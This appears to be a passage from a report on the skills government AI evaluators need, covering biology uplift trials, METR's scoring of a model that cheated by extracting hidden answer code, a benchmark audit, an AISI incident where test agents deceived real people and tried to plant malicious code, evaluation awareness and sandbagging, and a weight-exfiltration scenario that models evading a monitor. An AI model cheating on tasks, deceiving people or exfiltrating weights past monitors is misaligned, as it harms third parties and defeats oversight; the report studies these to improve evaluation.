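Such a trial requires skills beyond virology. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI, reports that the trial took dedicated work from four people for over a year. He considers talent, "especially excellent ops", a bigger constraint than money.

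**Trial design.** An independent statistician assigned the groups, and two coordinators collected samples under code names and shuffled them so that the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The team found that it had set the threshold for virus production too high for the small amount of material it had supplied, a mistake that took laboratory knowledge to recognise. It lowered the threshold after the study ended but before anyone analysing the results knew who was in which group. Without this blinding, critics could reasonably have suspected the team of helping one side.

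The designers also had to decide whether to add models released during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, about two weeks before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines* favours fixing the model version, which makes clear which AI the result describes, but fixing it here would have made the results out of date even sooner.

A power calculation takes more than statistical training, because somebody has to guess the success rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. With the superforecasters' figures, the formula above gives about 280 people per group.

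There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, experts may well forget how hard their work is for a beginner. A team needs virologists to judge whether an answer is right, but perhaps shouldn't rely on them to predict how well a novice will do.

Participants took biosafety training, and the designers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could build on one task's product to make something dangerous. An independent ethics board approved the protocol, and a separate advisory board considered whether publishing the results would be risky. The advisory board included a representative from each of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but a government team would probably want more distance from the companies it tests.

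The researchers advertised at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, which is high attendance for a daily eight-week study. But 81% were undergraduates, so someone who understands the threat model has to judge whether Boston students who are free for the summer adequately represent a would-be attacker, who may be less able or much more determined.

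**Behavioural science.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that control participants may use AI at home or pick up tips from the other group. In the trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use. Excluding them changed no conclusion, but others may have used AI and not reported it. Use also varied widely within the AI group, and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. The trial measured what these participants achieved with AI, and practised users may be able to achieve much more.

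AISI has recruited for some of these skills. An earlier notice for a behavioural research scientist, published when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, listed designing laboratory trials, writing questionnaires and spotting participants who cheat or make little effort. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026) describes someone who turns vague research questions into workable plans, puts the technical work in order and deals with government partners such as the defence laboratory Dstl. Its notice for a senior software engineer (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a dedicated engineering group that builds shared tools for the team's projects.

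None of AISI's job notices for the biological-models scientist, virologist, behavioural scientist or programme manager mentions research-ethics approval. AISI may get help with this from elsewhere in government or from outside laboratories, but a team that wants to run its own trials needs someone who has obtained such approval before.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Staff |
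|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether a model, or a person using it, knows the answer | An estimated $0.4 million to $2.9 million to create, according to METR; cheap to repeat | Subject specialists to write and check questions; engineers to run them |
| Expert review | Whether an answer is sound and would matter in practice | Specialists' time, up to several weeks per model | Experienced biologists and chemists, some with security vetting |
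| Laboratory trial | Whether people achieve more with AI than without it | $1.9 million and over a year for the 2025 trial | Trial designers, statisticians, laboratory and safety staff, recruiters, behavioural scientists |

A laboratory trial costs about as much as a good question set, but it needs a wider range of staff and takes far longer. Question-set evaluations can also involve human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, but they did not have to handle living cells.

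Some newer tests fall between question sets and laboratory trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that tidy exam questions leave out. Such tests still require biologists to judge what the data show.

Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power. Romero-Severson and colleagues put volunteers through a laboratory protocol and concluded, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for this work. They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators rarely face a single yes-or-no decision. The 2025 controlled trial partly supports them, because its step-by-step records were more informative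 than its primary endpoint. But those records are useful largely because the trial had a control group. Without one, a researcher who watches a novice succeed with AI can't tell whether the novice would have succeeded anyway.

### Whether old null results still count

The trial had a null result, meaning it found no significant effect. It tested models from mid-2025, and companies had already released newer ones when the researchers published the result in February 2026.

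The METR author argues that the trial is still very informative. It surprised most experts, and it measured how often novices succeed without AI, which people had previously argued about. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028. After learning the trial's result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

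Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, have since reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 went on to succeed, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

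But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 people began the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded. The success rate from that point was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect later trials could find more uplift.

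This is a strong objection to using the trial as reassurance about current models. However, the 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose a workable plan may already have been more able. Hong and colleagues also found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so the AI may more often have failed to correct people's mistakes than caused them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers lacking tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice.

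Evidence that AI helps novices should stay relevant, because newer models will probably help at least as much, but evidence that it doesn't help becomes less relevant as models improve. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A 2025 null result should therefore give little reassurance to a minister deciding on safeguards for a 2026 model. The internet-only success rate should stay useful for longer, at least until AI becomes so common in search engines that nobody can run a control group without it.

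The METR author proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests still predict anything. He adds that this suits only releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later, which rules out downloadable models. Two trials a year would also require a permanent team. Shared tasks and shared infrastructure would help, and *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the solutions that emerged from interviews with 16 people who work on such studies.

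The repeat trials might also have to be much larger. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6% and the AI group's rose to 11%, a trial would need about 700 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A government that can't recruit that many people will have to rely on finer measures of progress, and on biologists who can say which steps matter.

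## Revising the tests: cheating, flawed benchmarks and failed containment

Tests that run on computers are much quicker to repeat than a laboratory trial, but they also go out of date, and evaluators often notice only when a result looks wrong. Three events in 2026 show what adaptation, in a narrower sense than futurists use, requires of technical staff.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

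The time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair sample |
| Count cheating as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Finding a way round the task shows the ability to do it |

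All three assumptions are doubtful. The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, probably understates a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for software engineering when it has only found the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

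The figures differ so much because of how METR calculates a horizon. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that it fits a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. The formula can be rewritten as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6. With that slope, the horizon is about 10 hours if the curve passes through 40% success on 20-hour tasks, and about 200 hours if it passes through 80%. Doubling the success rate on the longest tasks therefore multiplies the horizon by about 20. Because there are few such tasks, a handful of scoring decisions can cause this change.

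None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as anything the model attempted. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that evaluators need tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes, or they can't put an upper limit on its ability.

METR called none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on reviewers having caught the cheating, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That seems reasonable, although a government would probably prefer not to depend on the developer's scores.

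Detecting when models cheat on tests takes a lot of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. Reviewers have to program well enough to tell an exploit from an unexpected but legitimate solution.

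Someone also has to choose the scoring rule, preferably before seeing how each option would change the result. AISI includes scoring in its preregistered plans. But a plan can't anticipate every form of cheating, so METR's decision to publish all three figures seems better than picking one.

### Auditing a benchmark problem by problem

A score can also be wrong because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the existing code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see.

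By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI started with the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. To find a flaw, a reviewer has to compare the bug report with the hidden tests and work out whether a correct fix could still fail them.

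At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because models had failed them. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time. Some of the apparent slowdown in AI progress may therefore have come from models running out of solvable problems.

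OpenAI audited only problems that models failed. Tests that wrongly accept a bad fix would mostly turn up among the problems that models pass, so a government team that copies the method should also audit some of those.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test problems or answers during training, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. To check, it had GPT-5 question three models from different developers over 15 turns per problem, while another model judged how much they revealed. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

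An auditor needs to be able to solve the problem being audited. That alone isn't enough, since three experts had checked every problem when OpenAI compiled the benchmark in 2024. The later reviewers also had results from 64 runs per problem, which showed them where to look. Their 828 reviews (six for each of 138 problems) would take one engineer about half a year even at an hour each, though OpenAI does not give a time. Auditing a virology test in the same way would require virologists, who are harder to hire.

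OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Because OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, a government institute has good reason to do some of this auditing itself.

### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI had to deal with agents that had acted against real people and organisations during a comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They tried to deceive people and, in the most serious case, to get malicious code into public software. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

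Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These fractions are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused material that agents in earlier runs had left online.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems, but the sandbox did little to protect anyone outside AISI. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough.

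Isolating the test takes network engineers who can let an agent fetch the tools it needs and block the rest. AISI already had such controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Somebody also has to confirm that the agent can complete the task in the intended way. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks models are more likely to break the rules when a task is nearly impossible. But some agents broke the rules even when their instructions were correct.

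**Watching the runs.** The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI discovered it the following Tuesday, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but is now introducing some that can flag or block an action immediately. The people who set this up have to know the task well enough to say which actions fall outside it, and somebody has to be on call at weekends.

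Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The person on duty needs the authority to end an expensive evaluation before anyone knows exactly what has happened.

**Investigating.** AISI's staff scanned the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and had experts read them. It is still unclear whether the agents were explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI says nobody told them, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but OpenAI says the prompt forbade both of its agent's actions, according to the Australian news site Country News. Both accounts could be true if the prompts differed between runs. To settle such a dispute, investigators need the exact prompt and settings for every run.

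AISI told GitHub, where much of this took place, before it published anything, and contacted the other affected parties. It also plans an independent review by METR. Disclosure needs a writer who can explain the institute's mistakes without playing them down, and can leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. This is the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

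What the July runs show depends on whether the agent knew the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it misunderstood its situation, and clearer instructions might correct that. If it knew they were real, it was willing to deceive them to finish a task, which would be much more worrying. Containment has to cover both cases, because the people deceived would be no better off if the agent had been mistaken.

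A model's capability score can also be too low if the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one check for this, in which an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating.

Such a check works only while the model's written reasoning is a reasonable guide to what it is doing. If a developer trains a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training.

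METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as reasoning about the evaluation environment. It still found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and would probably detect something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

If misbehaviour in a test is a bad sign and good behaviour might be one too, it is unclear what test result would be reassuring. METR's answer is to look for evidence outside the test. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A government evaluator therefore has to know when more testing won't help and the institute should negotiate for better access.

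Evaluators can also run the same task in an artificial-looking version and a realistic one, and compare the model's behaviour. But the model is harder to contain in the realistic version. A simulated internet is safe but probably easy for the model to recognise, while access to the real one caused the trouble in July. Test designers need to understand both realism and containment, or work closely with someone who does.

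### What revision costs

The main argument against frequent revision is that it breaks comparisons over time. Version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

The new suite changed the results for old models as well. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, a horizon would grow about 4.6-fold at the old rate and 6.9-fold at the new one. Most of that difference came from the choice of tasks, but a minister who saw only those two figures could easily conclude that AI progress had accelerated.

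METR published both its old and its new estimates. It had also moved to new testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software, and found that the software explained relatively little of the difference between the estimates. But it re-scored only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A government institute could ask developers to keep retired models available to it for re-scoring.

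A team that has kept its raw results can correct its analysis without running the models again, which is much cheaper than changing the tasks. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR recorded it in a dated public log.

The same post also reports that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of occasionally failing one, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Better performance can therefore produce a lower score, and an evaluation team needs someone who knows this before it reports that a model has got worse.

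Changes to the scaffold, the software around a model, can matter even more. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, with one scaffold and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. Either score would be hard to interpret a year later without a record of the scaffold used.

A team can measure the trend with a fixed set of tasks and revise the rest, but models eventually pass nearly all the fixed tasks. The results are then still comparable over time, but ministers learn very little from them. It is probably better to correct errors immediately, replace tasks in occasional batches, and run several models on both the old and new versions each time. The team shouldn't wait for the next batch to fix a flaw that could affect a decision about safeguards.

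### Behaviours that an assessor can observe

Adaptability is hard to assess in an interview. The events of 2026 suggest more specific behaviours that an employer could look for in a candidate's past work or test with an exercise.

| Behaviour | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring a saturated test | Named in advance the score above which the test would no longer be informative, and started on a replacement before models reached it | Dropped the test after an awkward result |
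| Handling cheating | Wrote a scoring rule, applied it to every model and showed how other rules would change the result | Removed suspicious runs without saying so |
| Auditing items | Checked passes as well as failures, and had a second person confirm each flaw | Blamed the benchmark after a low score |
| Re-scoring old results | Ran old models on the new version, and listed those that were no longer available | Joined old and new scores in one trend line without a note |
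| Recording a change of method | Dated the change, gave the reason and estimated its effect | Overwrote the old figures |
| Containing a test | Reconsidered permissions for each new model, and stopped a run on incomplete evidence | Reused last year's settings because nothing had gone wrong |

To test the second behaviour, an assessor could give candidates 20 transcripts, a few of which contain cheating, and ask them to score the runs and defend their scoring rule. This would take an afternoon and would probably reveal more than asking candidates how they cope with change.

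Designing the replacement tests is a separate skill, and models don't yet seem to be much help with it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

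## Scanning and forecasting: the UK institute's Strategic Awareness team

Building a new test takes months, so an evaluation team needs some idea of when its current tests will become too easy for new models. Evaluation already tends to lag behind deployment, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interview with Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI. The institute has had a Strategic Awareness team to look further ahead.

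### What the team was hired to do

In spring 2025, AISI wanted the team to prepare the government for artificial general intelligence (AGI), its shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. *Technical Engagement Lead*, an AISI vacancy notice from that time, describes work that includes scenario-based foresight, tracking key developments, and giving presentations and demonstrations to senior officials.

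The October description of the team, in AISI's *Research Scientist* (2025), no longer mentions scenarios, though the team may have kept using them. It lists four tasks for the team: doing quick studies of important uncertainties about where AI is heading, tracking indicators and warning signals, writing briefs for decision-makers, and helping with policy and preparedness.

The briefs had their own manager, the *Product Lead, Strategic Awareness*, and AISI's notice for the job was online in March 2026. When a company releases a new model, the product lead quickly writes a report explaining what it means for different policy areas. The product lead also monitors online sources for new developments, which is the closest any of the notices comes to horizon scanning, and interviews readers about how to make the briefs more useful.

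AISI wanted research scientists with a "T-shaped" profile, which combines broad knowledge of frontier AI with deep knowledge of a topic or method. The broad knowledge includes how companies train models, how testers evaluate them, what chips they need and how quickly people adopt them. The deep knowledge can be of a topic, such as the labour market or AI outside the West, or a method, such as forecasting, quantitative modelling or national security indicators. AISI also asked for data analysis, clear writing and skill at finding a good approach to a vague question, but did not expect every candidate to have all of these skills and knowledge.

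Because forecasting is only one of several acceptable specialisms, AISI could fill every post with people who fit the profile and still have nobody who forecasts well. It also didn't ask applicants for a record of past forecasts. Applicants for the Product Lead post had to write about a technical development from the previous week, explain its implications for a senior policymaker, and answer a panel's questions. This is a good test of briefing, but it doesn't show whether an applicant's predictions tend to come true.

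### What has become of the team

It is unclear whether Strategic Awareness still exists under that name. In a notice that was online on 1 May 2026, AISI sought a head for an "Insights" function made up of three teams:

- Situational Awareness reports rapidly on AI trends and what they mean for government.
- Risk Analysis maintains a matrix of AI risks for use across government.
- Assessment works with the intelligence and science assessment community to combine evidence from all kinds of sources.

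The first of these sounds much like the Product Lead's job, so AISI may have renamed the team or merged it into Insights. But AISI had recruited the Strategic Awareness scientists into its research unit, and the new head was to work with that unit on the institute's view of where AI is going, so the scientists may have stayed there. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles in late November, so it doesn't show what happened to the team.

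The skills AISI asked for changed more clearly than the name did. The head of Insights needed experience using or producing intelligence assessments and working with the national security or science assessment community. Candidates also had to hold developed vetting already, a demanding security clearance that usually requires at least ten years of UK residence, according to AISI's careers page. Technical expertise in AI was welcome but optional. Very few researchers from universities or AI companies could have applied.

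Intelligence analysts are used to incomplete and deceptive sources, which should help them judge what another country's laboratories can do. They are less likely to notice when a trend depends on the computing budget used in a test. The head would have to rely on colleagues to notice this, some of whom might be paid more. AISI offered the head of three teams £71,525 to £79,440, and had offered the Product Lead £85,000 to £95,000.

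### Choosing what to watch

The team's main public work is a 2025 report. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and held a workshop with AISI's researchers to identify what current systems still couldn't do. They chose eight indicators of progress. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the report, gives examples of evidence to look for:

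| Limitation | Possible sign of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | AI wins in competitions judged by people, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
| Learning on the job | Real products in which a model adjusts itself to new knowledge |
| Original insight | AI-written papers in leading journals, or more AI hypotheses that survive testing |

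Some of these signs would appear sooner than others. Peer review often takes months, so by the time a leading journal publishes an AI-written paper, the model that wrote it may be two generations old. Techniques that let a model adjust itself would probably appear in research papers before they reached products, which would give a team more time to react. Whoever chooses the indicators therefore needs to know how AI research turns into products and roughly how long that takes.

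AISI acknowledges that Heitmann and colleagues mostly interviewed experts who believe that larger versions of today's language models could lead to AGI. Experts who expect AGI to require a different kind of system might have suggested other signs, so the team could miss progress on such systems.

The report's summary also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In October 2025, AISI cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and noted that this trend would lead to month-long tasks by 2030. By May 2026, AISI had calculated from METR's results that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months. At that rate, the same number of doublings would take 60% as long, which moves the forecast from the start of 2030 to roughly spring 2028. This conversion is rough because the first estimate is for tasks that models complete half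 the time and the second is for tasks they complete 80% of the time.

### A trend that kept speeding up

In November 2025, AISI estimated from its own cyber tests that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, says performance in some areas was doubling at that rate. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In May, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

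If the time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A one-hour horizon grows to about 2.8 hours in a year if it doubles every eight months, and to about 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. An official who read the public report in December and planned on the slower rate would have expected less than half the growth implied by AISI's estimate two months later.

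AISI tested how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests the estimate is fairly robust for past models, but the range doesn't show how much the future rate could vary. The next two models were well above the trend. AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a law. To turn the curve into a forecast, someone has to judge how likely the trend is to continue and what might speed it up or slow it down.

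The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. The doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024, which implies annual growth of about 2.3-fold and 4.3-fold. One reason to prefer the recent period is that companies now train models differently, but it contains fewer models.

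According to AISI, raising the cap on a test's computing budget also changes how fast frontier AI appears to improve, because newer models benefit more from larger budgets. A forecaster who doesn't know how the tests are run could easily mistake the effect of a test setting for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### What this does to a test-building schedule

Suppose the institute starts work today on a test that takes five months to build, as its hardened cyber range did. The best models have a one-hour horizon, and the institute wants the horizon to stay below the test's length for a year after the test is finished. The test must therefore be longer than the horizon expected 17 months from now.

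| Doubling time | One-hour horizon after a year | Time until it reaches 12 hours | Minimum length for the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 29 months | 4.4 hours |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 hours | 18 months | 10.6 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 17 months | 12.3 hours |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 hours | 15 months | 17.7 hours |

The longest task in AISI's suite of shorter cyber tests is 12 hours long. A one-hour horizon would have taken more than two years to reach that length at the November rate, and less than a year and a half at the February rate. The minimum lengths are also somewhat low, because a model completes tasks at its horizon 80% of the time. A test would need longer tasks to still separate good models from very good ones at the end of the period.

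Longer tests take more expert time to prepare. Timing three experts on ten tasks takes about 130 hours if each task lasts 4.4 hours, and about 530 hours if each lasts 17.7 hours. AISI already has few such timings for its longest tasks. If the faster rate is right, someone has to book the security experts well before the current tests become too easy, and has to persuade a manager to spend money replacing a test that still works.

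By May, AISI was near the limit of what it could measure. Only six of its tasks lasted eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI couldn't tell whether these models marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, partly because it had no harder tasks of this kind that they might fail. It was developing new ranges and adding active defences to make its tests more realistic.

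An institute can also design tests that stay useful when a forecast is wrong. If evaluators score a long task by the number of steps completed, a test that turns out too hard still shows how models are improving, while one that turns out too easy is much harder to make useful.

### How well people forecast AI

Calibration means that a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

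Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If seven of ten events forecast at 70% occur, the Wilson interval used for the cyber results runs from about 40% to 89%, so the forecaster could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. A team that makes a single prediction about 2030 will learn almost nothing about its skill for years. It would do better to make dozens of small forecasts each quarter, such as whether the next leading model will finish a given cyber range within ten attempts.

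A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Forecasters usually start from one, then adjust for what is special about the present case. If three of the last ten major releases had beaten the trend by a wide margin, 30% would be a sensible starting estimate of the chance that the next one will. The hard part is deciding which cases are comparable, as Lyptus's two doubling times illustrate.

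Knowing a lot about AI doesn't seem to be enough to forecast it well. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult competitive-programming problems. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one problem set.

That is a large error, but it concerns one benchmark, and a different problem set might have produced a different score. The median also doesn't show the forecasts of experts who expected more. Software can check answers to programming problems, and models do best in fields where checking is easy, according to AISI's summary of the 2025 report. Experts might have been more accurate about work that is harder to check.

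In the laboratory trial of AI assistance, virologists erred in the other direction and greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. So a team can't fix its forecasts by assuming that experts are too cautious. It could record forecasts of model scores separately from forecasts of what people achieve with the models, to see who is good at each kind.

### Setting triggers in advance

A trigger, or tripwire, is a threshold that a team sets in advance, along with the action it will take if something crosses it. Teams do this early because people are good at finding reasons to dismiss an alarming result, particularly when acting on it would be expensive.

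AISI measured the gap between open models and the leading closed ones at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute could agree, for example, that if the gap falls below three months, it will brief the National Cyber Security Centre within a fortnight and treat any dangerous ability in a closed model as likely to become public within the quarter. Someone with technical knowledge has to pick the measure, and someone who knows the government has to make sure the person warned can act on it.

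Small samples make triggers unreliable. Suppose the threshold is three successes in ten attempts on a cyber range. A model with a true success rate of 20% would cross it about a third of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% would fail to cross it about one time in six. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the consequences of each mistake. If crossing the threshold only means running 30 more attempts, false alarms do little harm and the threshold can be low. If it means asking a company to delay a release, the team needs better evidence first.

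A trigger must also be within the range the test can measure. AISI's cyber suite would be a poor basis for a trigger at a 20-hour horizon, because its longest task takes 12 hours. A better trigger for starting work on new tests would be the first model to complete half of the tasks longer than eight hours.

### From a scenario to a test specification

Scenarios written for policymakers are usually too broad to test. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which is not a statement of policy, describes five possible futures, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. A department can use them to check whether its plans would work in different futures, but they aren't specific enough for an engineer to build a cyber range from.

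AISI has recruited people to write much narrower scenarios. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an early 2026 recruitment notice for a new team, gives as examples a long cyberattack by an AI agent and a model that deceives its developer while working inside the company. The modellers have to explain how one event would lead to the next, what they are assuming, and how plausible the whole chain is. They then tell AISI's testers which tests would be most informative.

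Consider a model that steals its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while doing ordinary work for its developer. It has to gain access to the weights, copy them out of the network, avoid the monitoring system, and get them running somewhere else. With invented probabilities of 90%, 80%, 10% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that an attempt succeeds is:

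0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.5%

If the model is much better at avoiding the monitor, with an 80% chance of success, the total rises to 52%. Raising the first step from 90% to 100% instead would bring the total to only 7.2%. Testing the monitoring step is therefore most useful, provided the modellers are unsure about it. They can see this without accurate probabilities, as long as they know which of their assumptions are uncertain.

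AISI has built an evaluation along these lines, in which a model tries to smuggle out weights while completing a legitimate task, without a second language model noticing. To turn the scenario into such a test, somebody has to make several decisions:

| Part of the scenario | What the specification has to settle |
|---|---|
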